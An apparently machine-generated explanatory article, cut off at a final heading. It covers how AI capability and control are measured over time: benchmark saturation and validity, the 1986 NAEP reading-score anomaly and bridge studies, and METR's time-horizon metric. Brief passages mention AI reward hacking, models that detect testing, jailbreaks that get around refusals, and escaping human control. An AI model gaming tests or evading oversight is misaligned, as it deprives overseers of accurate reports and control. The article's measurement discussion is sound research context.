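# Periodic snapshots of what AI systems can do and how well they are controlled

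## What a snapshot of AI is and whom it serves

A snapshot of artificial intelligence (AI) is a measurement of many AI systems at about the same date by one stated method. Repeating it later by the same method shows what has changed. Some snapshots measure capability, which is what a system can do when it has good tools, instructions and computing power. Others measure control, which is how far a system stays within what its developers and operators permit. Most attention goes to the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given date.

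The proposal that governments should take such measurements regularly goes back to Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They observed that AI had repeatedly surprised governments, with facial recognition and deepfakes among their examples. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they convened experts now and then, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and ad hoc. The data needed already existed, because AI researchers routinely publish test results.

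Whittlestone and Clark's proposal separates measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. In facial recognition, for example, the Gender Shades project found in 2018 that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and a year later the US standards agency NIST found demographic disparities in a test of more than a hundred systems. Both were occasional audits, whereas Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results.

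They also predicted what would happen if governments did not measure AI themselves. Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy technology whose harms fall on others. Governments would know less and less about AI compared with industry, and deployments would surprise policymakers, who would respond with hurried, ill-informed laws. Others would then do the measuring, most likely bodies that industry pays to measure what suits its commercial interests. Some governments have since acted, including Britain with its AI Security Institute.

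### Cross-sections and panels

In *Panel Surveys*, Lipps (2021) distinguishes three survey designs. A cross-section measures its units once, a repeated cross-section asks a fresh sample the same questions each time, and a panel measures the same units repeatedly. The UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* defines a repeated cross-section slightly more loosely, allowing the questions to be similar rather than identical from one round to the next.

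With AI, the units are systems, and new ones keep arriving. The scores below are invented.

| System | January | July | Following January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Birch | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Cedar | not yet released | 63 | 63 |
| Dogwood | not yet released | not yet released | 71 |
| **Best score** | **52** | **63** | **71** |
| **Average score** | **49.5** | **54** | **58.25** |

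Read as a repeated cross-section, the table shows the best score rising by 19 points in a year, but read as a panel it shows no change, because every system ends with the score it had when it first appeared. Both readings are correct. Someone who wants to know what AI can now do needs the best score, while a hospital that bought Birch and still runs it needs Birch's row. The average needs more care because it also depends on which systems are included. If Birch's maker withdrew it before July, the July average would be 57.5 instead of 54, although no system had improved.

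Lipps describes how an unemployment rate can hold steady for years while many individuals lose and find jobs. AI products can also change while their names stay the same. As Whittlestone and Clark point out, developers keep updating systems after release, so a panel that retests the same product can catch a change that nobody announced. However, attrition weakens panels. In household surveys, people whose lives change are more likely to drop out, which biases the results. AI panels lose old models when developers retire them.

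Either kind of series depends on keeping the procedure constant, which Lipps says is necessary to measure true change. Where the procedure must change, statisticians have to link the old scores to the new, for instance by running both methods side by side in a bridge study.

### Capability as a ceiling

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions. A capability test is therefore meant to find a system's upper limit. Reliable success shows that the limit is at least that high, but failure may show only that the testers gave poor instructions or too little time. This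 is one reason *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

The ceiling itself is out of sight. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score is an inference about it, and that most evaluators infer by a rule they never state. The rule comes from classical test theory, a century-old model of human examinations:

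φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true ability and ε a random error that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson think this is a reasonable model of people and a poor one of AI, whose errors shift systematically with the test conditions. Their corrected version for a single question i is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s is the effect of the question's wording, r the effect of technical settings such as how much randomness the model uses, and g the effect of the surrounding context. More questions will not cancel r and g if every question shares the same settings. Two snapshots that differ in those settings can thus report different scores for systems of equal ability.

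### The three parts of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Measuring control requires looking at what the system tends to do, how strong its safeguards are, and how well people can oversee it.

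A system's propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. More capability is always better for a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a system that has to pick the fuller of two pots of money but is biased towards red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest bias leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias leads to the wrong choice. They therefore model success as a hill-shaped curve, high inside a band of acceptable propensity and low on either side.

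The experimenters used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The traits were mild, such as colour preference and risk aversion, and the experimenters had induced them. Measuring an unprompted tendency to deceive is a further step, particularly in a model that can tell it is being tested. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds more traits but also relies on system prompts to move models along the scale.

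A safeguard is a measure that stops misuse or unwanted action, such as trained refusal or a filter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two claims that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would accept as evidence that a safeguard is strong. The first is robustness, which means that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around the refusal. The second is usage monitoring, which means that if the model does help, people or automated monitors catch the user before the harm grows too large. A tester can check the first claim by attacking the refusals and the second by counting the harmful uses that the monitors miss.

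Oversight means that people can see what an AI system does and stop it in time. For example, a company might need to oversee an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools with little supervision, while it works on the company's code overnight. Some firms require a person to approve each action, but this offers less protection if the person approves everything out of habit, a tendency known as automation bias.

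A capability score alone does not show how much risk a system poses. Two systems with the same score on a hacking test can pose different risks if one developer uses filters and monitors how people use the system, while the other lets anyone download and modify it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the argument that a system cannot cause serious harm from the argument that it can but is restricted. The second argument fails if someone steals the model. How capable a system must be to escape human control also depends on its surroundings, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicts that this threshold will rise as oversight improves. Capability still matters to risk because it limits how much harm a system can do if every safeguard fails.

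### Benchmarks and how they mislead

Most capability figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

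Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that takes questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how well a model calculates with large ones. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

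Even a valid benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. For example, several frontier models have scored above 90 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave MMLU out, though a developer can have reasons other than saturation for leaving out a score.

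*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and near 0 when their scores are well apart. The calculation uses the square root of each test's size in place of its actual size, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate. On a test of 10,000 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90% give an index of about 0.78, which counts as high. If the fifth-best score is 80% instead, the index falls to about 0.002.

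By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. This count is uncertain because, under other assumptions about test size, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The index also rises when the top models cluster at a low score and the task remains unsolved, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get a system to perform at its best. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026).

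Part of that effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the related SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. With the standard scaffold, the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart. They conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model, which is probably too strong as a general rule. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, and found reliability ranging from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

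### What readers need

Scientists need data they can reuse: the exact version of each system, the test date, the settings and preferably the individual answers. Research papers often omit these. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one then available by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was only a third as large among papers that stated their test date, so errors in estimated dates may explain part of the overall figure. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A good snapshot shows researchers what the best systems could do when they ran their tests.

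Analysts need to see trends, and often to compare two of them. Whittlestone and Clark imagine a government discovering that AI for cyberattack is developing much faster than AI for defence. To see this, the government would need measurements of both over the same period, with the method for each unchanged throughout.

Politicians need a plain statement with a date on it. They face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An undated finding makes this worse. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* stated that existing AI systems were not capable of undermining human control. A minister who repeats that two years later is applying it to systems the report did not assess. Findings also have to reach the officials who make the decisions, and Whittlestone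 and Clark warned that a government could set up a measurement body whose results never do.

Whoever the reader is, three questions apply to every snapshot, including each of those in the sections that follow:

1. What did the measurers sample? This covers both the systems and the tasks.
2. What did they keep fixed from one edition to the next?
3. What may a reader conclude?

The invented table covers every system on the market, and the test and its settings stayed the same throughout. A reader can therefore conclude that the best available system scored 19 points higher after a year. The table doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous, because nobody measured control.

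## How a changed test broke the American reading trend in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what pupils know and can do, lost a data point from its reading trend in 1986 because its procedure had changed. NAEP began in 1969, and by the 1980s it tested a national sample of about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. It is a repeated cross-section, so it does not follow individual pupils or schools over time (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*).

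Reading scores normally change slowly. The average for 17-year-olds stayed between 285 and 290 on NAEP's 500-point scale in every published assessment from 1971 to 1999, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. But in the 1986 results, scores fell sharply from 1984 among 17-year-olds and less steeply among nine-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly.

NAEP's staff did not believe the falls were real. Its executive director, Archie Lapointe, said that if they were, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem" (Rothman 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). The 13-year-olds' reading scores and the scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline. Chester Finn, an assistant secretary at the Education Department, however, thought something might have gone wrong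 with reading rather than with the test. NAEP held back its trend report while both organisations investigated.

### What had changed since 1984

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) had taken over NAEP in 1983 and redesigned it. Before then, a tape recording read the questions aloud and set the pace in some subjects, so everyone in a room had to work through the same booklet. ETS instead sorted the questions into blocks and combined the blocks into many booklets, which it handed out in rotation. The new design produced more information, but the same question could now come early in one booklet and late in another.

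ETS changed the design again for 1986. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) describes a new definition of age eligibility, a plan to test four subjects, and a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year. The grades sampled also changed, from 4, 8 and 12 to 3, 7 and 11.

Many of the reading questions were the same as in 1984, but their positions in the booklets and the questions around them had changed. This mattered because ETS analysed the answers with item response theory, a statistical method that places pupils and questions on one scale and assumes that a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question, not on where the question appears. But a pupil who runs out of time gets the last question wrong however well they read. *Context Effects*, a NAEP technical note, warns that changes in context and time pressure can produce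 unacceptably large errors when the aim is to measure small changes over time.

### The 1988 bridge study

*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), the first technical investigation, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out the design changes or estimate their effect from the existing data. Pupils in 1984 and 1986 had taken different versions of the test, so there was no way to separate a change in the pupils from the change in method.

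NAEP therefore collected new data. In 1988 it gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of pupils. Since comparable pupils took the two versions in the same year, any difference between their results, beyond chance, had to come from the method. The calculation rests on a simple sum:

observed change from 1984 to 1986 = change in pupils + effect of the new method

The bridge study estimates the last term, and subtracting it from the observed change leaves the change in pupils. This works only if the new method affected pupils in 1986 the same way it did in 1988.

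The official report on the anomaly is Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, it concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend, which shows almost no movement between the years on either side:

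| Age | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 211 | 212 |
| 13 | 257 | 257 |
| 17 | 289 | 290 |

Most of the apparent fall at ages 9 and 17 therefore came from the method. The new method must also have inflated the 13-year-olds' scores, which had seemed to rise slightly but showed a slight decline once corrected. Checking whether the results were plausible could not catch this error, because a slight rise was plausible. NAEP's staff had treated the 13-year-olds' scores as normal, and had even used them as evidence that the other results were flawed.

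The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes a number of very small effects that together contributed substantially to the fall in reading scores, though none could have caused it alone. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, attributes the fall "in part" to the changed order and context of the questions. Haertel, who led the Education Department's review in 1988, wrote in 2016 that the reasons might never be fully understood.

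The official report's best-known advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure". It also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-range trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### Linking through common test-takers

Linking two tests means putting their scores on one scale. The simplest way is to give both tests to the same test-takers. The National Research Council notes that human test-takers may tire during the second test or pick up hints from the first. The usual alternative is to divide a large group at random and give each half one of the tests.

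The same method works for tests of AI systems. Suppose the best AI system scores 61 on this year's test. Next year the testers introduce a new test, and the best system scores 59, an apparent fall of 2 points. The testers also give both tests to several systems that have not changed, and these score an average of 6 points lower on the new test. A score of 59 on the new test corresponds to 65 on the old one, so the best system has improved by 4 points.

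This correction assumes that the new test costs every system the same 6 points. Here is a case in which it does not:

| Unchanged system | Old test | New test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 35 | 33 | 2 |
| Fir | 45 | 39 | 6 |
| Hazel | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| **Average** | **45** | **39** | **6** |

The average difference is still 6, but stronger systems lose more. Linear equating allows for this by matching the spread of the scores as well as their average:

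old-scale score = M₁ + (S₁ / S₂) × (new score − M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the unchanged systems' average scores on the old and new tests, and S₁ and S₂ are the standard deviations, which measure spread. In the table, the old scores are spread 10/6 times as widely as the new ones, so the best system's 59 becomes 45 + (10/6) × (59 − 39), or about 78, and the rise of 4 points becomes a rise of 17.

Neither answer is reliable, because no unchanged system scored above 45 on the new test and the calculation has to extrapolate well beyond that score. A good bridge study needs test-takers near the top of the range. If the old test is still hard enough, the testers should also give it to the new best system.

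### Linking through common tasks

The other approach is to give different test-takers some of the same tasks, called anchors. Suppose last year's best system solves 30 of 50 anchors and this year's solves 32, a rise from 60% to 64%. If a percentage point on the anchors corresponds to a point on the old test, the best system has again improved by 4 points, and the new test must be about 6 points harder than the old one. However, a difference of two tasks could be due to chance, so more anchors would give a more reliable estimate.

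Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* sets out the conditions for linking tests through common questions. The common questions must represent the content of the whole test, they must appear in the same context each time, and the testing procedure must stay the same. NAEP repeated the wording of its 1984 questions, but that alone met none of these conditions. The link failed in 1986, and NAEP repaired it in 1988 with a link through comparable test-takers.

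An anchor question can also become easier or harder without being changed. Kolen cites Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain, which NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because pupils had become better at science.

Even a sound link between two tests may not hold for every group. When researchers linked North Carolina's state mathematics test to NAEP, they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Links also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council suggests that teaching had moved closer to the content of the state tests, whose results carried consequences, and that this made those tests easier for each new group of pupils.

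### Two assessments side by side

NAEP's lasting remedy was to run two assessments. The long-term trend assessment kept the old questions and procedures to keep its scores comparable with those of the 1970s, while "main NAEP" could change with what schools taught. Kolen writes that NAEP separated the two after 1986 because of the anomaly, but Haertel dates the split in reading to 1984, when ETS began collecting data by the old and new methods in parallel. The anomaly probably made this transitional arrangement permanent. Main NAEP completed the separation in the early 1990s, when it adopted new scales and started new trend lines.

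The trend assessment became narrower as it aged. NAEP had once assessed more than 20 areas, but the separate trend assessment covered only reading, mathematics, writing and science (Stedman, 2009, *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*). Technical problems ended the writing trend. The science test dated from before DNA testing and the Hubble Space Telescope, and NAEP dropped it after 1999. The reading and mathematics tests still follow objectives written around 1980.

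Running two programmes also cost more money. NAEP postponed the trend assessment planned for 2016, first to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budget reasons. The assessment has since resumed, and Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students but warning signs* (2026) covers the latest results.

Two assessments of the same subject can also disagree about the size of a gap between groups. In 1996, boys scored higher than girls on both science assessments. But among pupils of about 13, the gap between the median boy and the median girl was more than twice as large on the trend assessment as on the other, after Kolen's adjustment for the different scales. This may be partly because the trend assessment used more multiple-choice questions. A reader who wants to know the size of the gap has to decide which test measures the more relevant kind of science.

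Even the trend assessment changed in 2004, when NAEP ended the tape-recorded pacing, removed "I don't know" as an answer and began to offer accommodations to pupils with disabilities. This time it ran the old and new versions side by side from the start. Nine-year-olds averaged 219 on the old version and 216 on the new one. Their average in 1999 had been 212, so without the bridge study a gain of 7 points would have looked like a gain of 4.

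Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, argues that main NAEP should have small, frequent revisions instead of rare, large ones. Shepard thinks comparisons between neighbouring assessments matter more than comparisons across many decades, and that a test that never changes can miss progress in material schools have newly begun to teach. But many small revisions may add up to a different test. After large revisions, NAEP has decided case by case whether to continue the trend. A bridge study found the 2005 and 2009 grade 12 mathematics tests similar enough to continue it, but the 2009 science revision was so extensive that NAEP started a new trend.

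### How AI systems differ from pupils

AI scores are also sensitive to procedure, such as the choice of scaffold, so the logic of a bridge study applies without alteration.

In one respect, results from different tests are easier to link for AI systems than for pupils. If a model keeps no memory between tasks, neither fatigue nor practice from the first test affects its score on the second. Testers can also give last year's model this year's test, whereas the nine-year-olds of 1984 were 13 by the time of the bridge study.

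That advantage lasts only as long as the model is available. If developers have retired all the systems from the last edition, nobody can run the bridge. Testers can keep copies of models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), but these may not include the strongest systems, which are the most important for the link. The link also has to be made quickly. In 1972 Congress requested a study to link eight commercial reading tests. The study cost $1 million and was technically sound, but the tests had changed so much by the time it came out that it was already obsolete.

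Anchors are less secure in AI than in schools. News coverage made one question about acid rain easier, but if anchor tasks leak into the data used to train new models, many can become easier at once. New systems then score higher on the anchors than their ability warrants, so the link exaggerates progress. Keeping anchors secret helps, and NAEP has done this with questions it intends to reuse. NAEP also benefits because pupils and schools gain little from a high score, whereas AI companies already advertise their benchmark scores. Even with NAEP's low stakes, Stedman worries that teaching to the test will make it a poorer measure of trends as it becomes more prominent.

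The range of ability also widens much faster among AI systems than among students. Nine-year-olds now score about 10 points higher in reading than in 1971, according to LA School Report, so questions from decades ago can still separate strong readers from weak ones. AI benchmarks can saturate within a few years, so a frozen trend test would soon fail to separate the most capable systems. Testers have to keep adding harder tasks and linking them to the old ones, and each link adds error. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a chain of five links has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

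Rapid progress in AI also makes measurement mistakes harder to notice. NAEP's staff investigated the 1986 results because reading scores hardly ever move much in two years. If a change of method added 10 points to the best AI score, the gain would look like an ordinary year's progress, and probably nobody would ask for a bridge study.

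## METR's time horizon, which measures ability in human working time

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures the ability of AI systems in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For example, METR predicts that a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

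Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmarks saturate quickly and have no common unit. Human time gave them a scale long enough to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, released in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the graph with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

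### From timed tasks to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes people 3 seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30. A program scores every task.

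METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For the 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

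Each model then tries each task several times. METR used to run about eight attempts per task. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it now routinely runs six, inside a scaffold it picks after trying the model on a separate set of tasks. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers also check for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing the task.

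The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Tasks from a large family of similar ones each get less weight. The formula can also take a form that is easier to calculate with:

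p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is one half. For an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the formula gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

The invented model has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A technical note by METR (2026) gives the general rule for any success rate p:

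p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. With a β of 2, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real curves are shallower, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

Longer tasks give AI agents more chances to fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the first results, observes that agents often have the skill for each single step but struggle to string many steps together. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If agents had a half-life, meaning a constant risk of failure for each minute of task length, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon.

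The measured gap is wider than that, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty for AI. METR's results page cites GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the curve, which moves the 80% point further from the 50% point.

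Many uses need a success rate above 80%. The invented model's 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How people misread the graph

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. Many readers misread it as the time a model can work by itself. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR. A task also doesn't count as long just because an AI spends a long time on it. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

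The length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, which Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported as AI getting "twice as good." A task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard for a machine.

METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily take over an employee's working day, though some people infer that it can.

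### The 2025 trend and Time Horizon 1.1

In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon becomes about 3.4 times as long each year. METR kept adding models to the graph for the rest of 2025, using the same task suite.

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Many of the removed and altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

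METR re-scored 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been far from the frontier when they came out, and the oldest would have needed a substantially different scaffold. Here are five of the re-scored models, with their horizons in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
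| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These models had not changed, so the differences come from the method and from chance. Time horizon estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time measured from 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the tasks without rigid selection rules.

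Mixing figures from the two versions gives misleading comparisons. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one suggests that Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.3 times as long, but the ratio is 2.1 on the original suite and 1.5 on version 1.1. The older figures also remain in circulation. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, introduces Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, while METR's figure later that month was 5 hours 20 minutes.

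METR ran a bridge study on the change of software, testing five models on the original tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 under Inspect and o3's fell from 94 to 78, with no consistent direction across the models. On the new suite, three models scored almost the same under either. METR therefore attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

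The earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, have only their original scores, so METR combines these with the new scores to draw a trend from 2019. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original series had by then. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two trends share their first three points.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. A technique called regularisation had been making every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A version 1.1 figure recorded in February can therefore differ from the corrected one, even though the tasks and answers are the same.

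### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, explaining that the benchmark was nearly saturated.

A curve gives a good estimate of the 50% point only if the model fails many tasks longer than that. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than double the length of the longest task.

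METR's March 2026 note shows how much the estimate then depended on details. In one experiment, METR counted Opus 4.6 as having solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve of success rate against task length shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

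METR also removed the tasks that are publicly available online, about 15% of the suite. For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine, rather than a result of the model having seen the solutions in training, since Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. It suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

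METR (2026) concluded in a February progress report that extending the method to stronger models would require even longer tasks. In May the group added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite. On its results page, METR lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon and warns readers not to treat the graph as a complete record of the most capable systems.

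### The November 2026 update

METR published its next version on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and tasks that are more open-ended.

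The longer tasks let METR estimate time horizons for the best models again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, which is roughly a working week.

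A doubling time of 3.6 months means that the horizon grows about tenfold a year. The seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper comes from a trend that starts in 2019, so comparing the two figures does not show that progress has become twice as fast. Version 1.1 already had a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to the original graph, but that figure matches the later trend from 2023.

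To compare horizons across the two versions, readers also need to know which older models METR re-scored on the new suite and which tasks it removed. Newsroom America's summary omits both. The January revision changed GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% even though the model was the same, so the change in tasks alone could explain a difference of that size between a version 1.1 figure and one from November.

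### Tasks that need judgement

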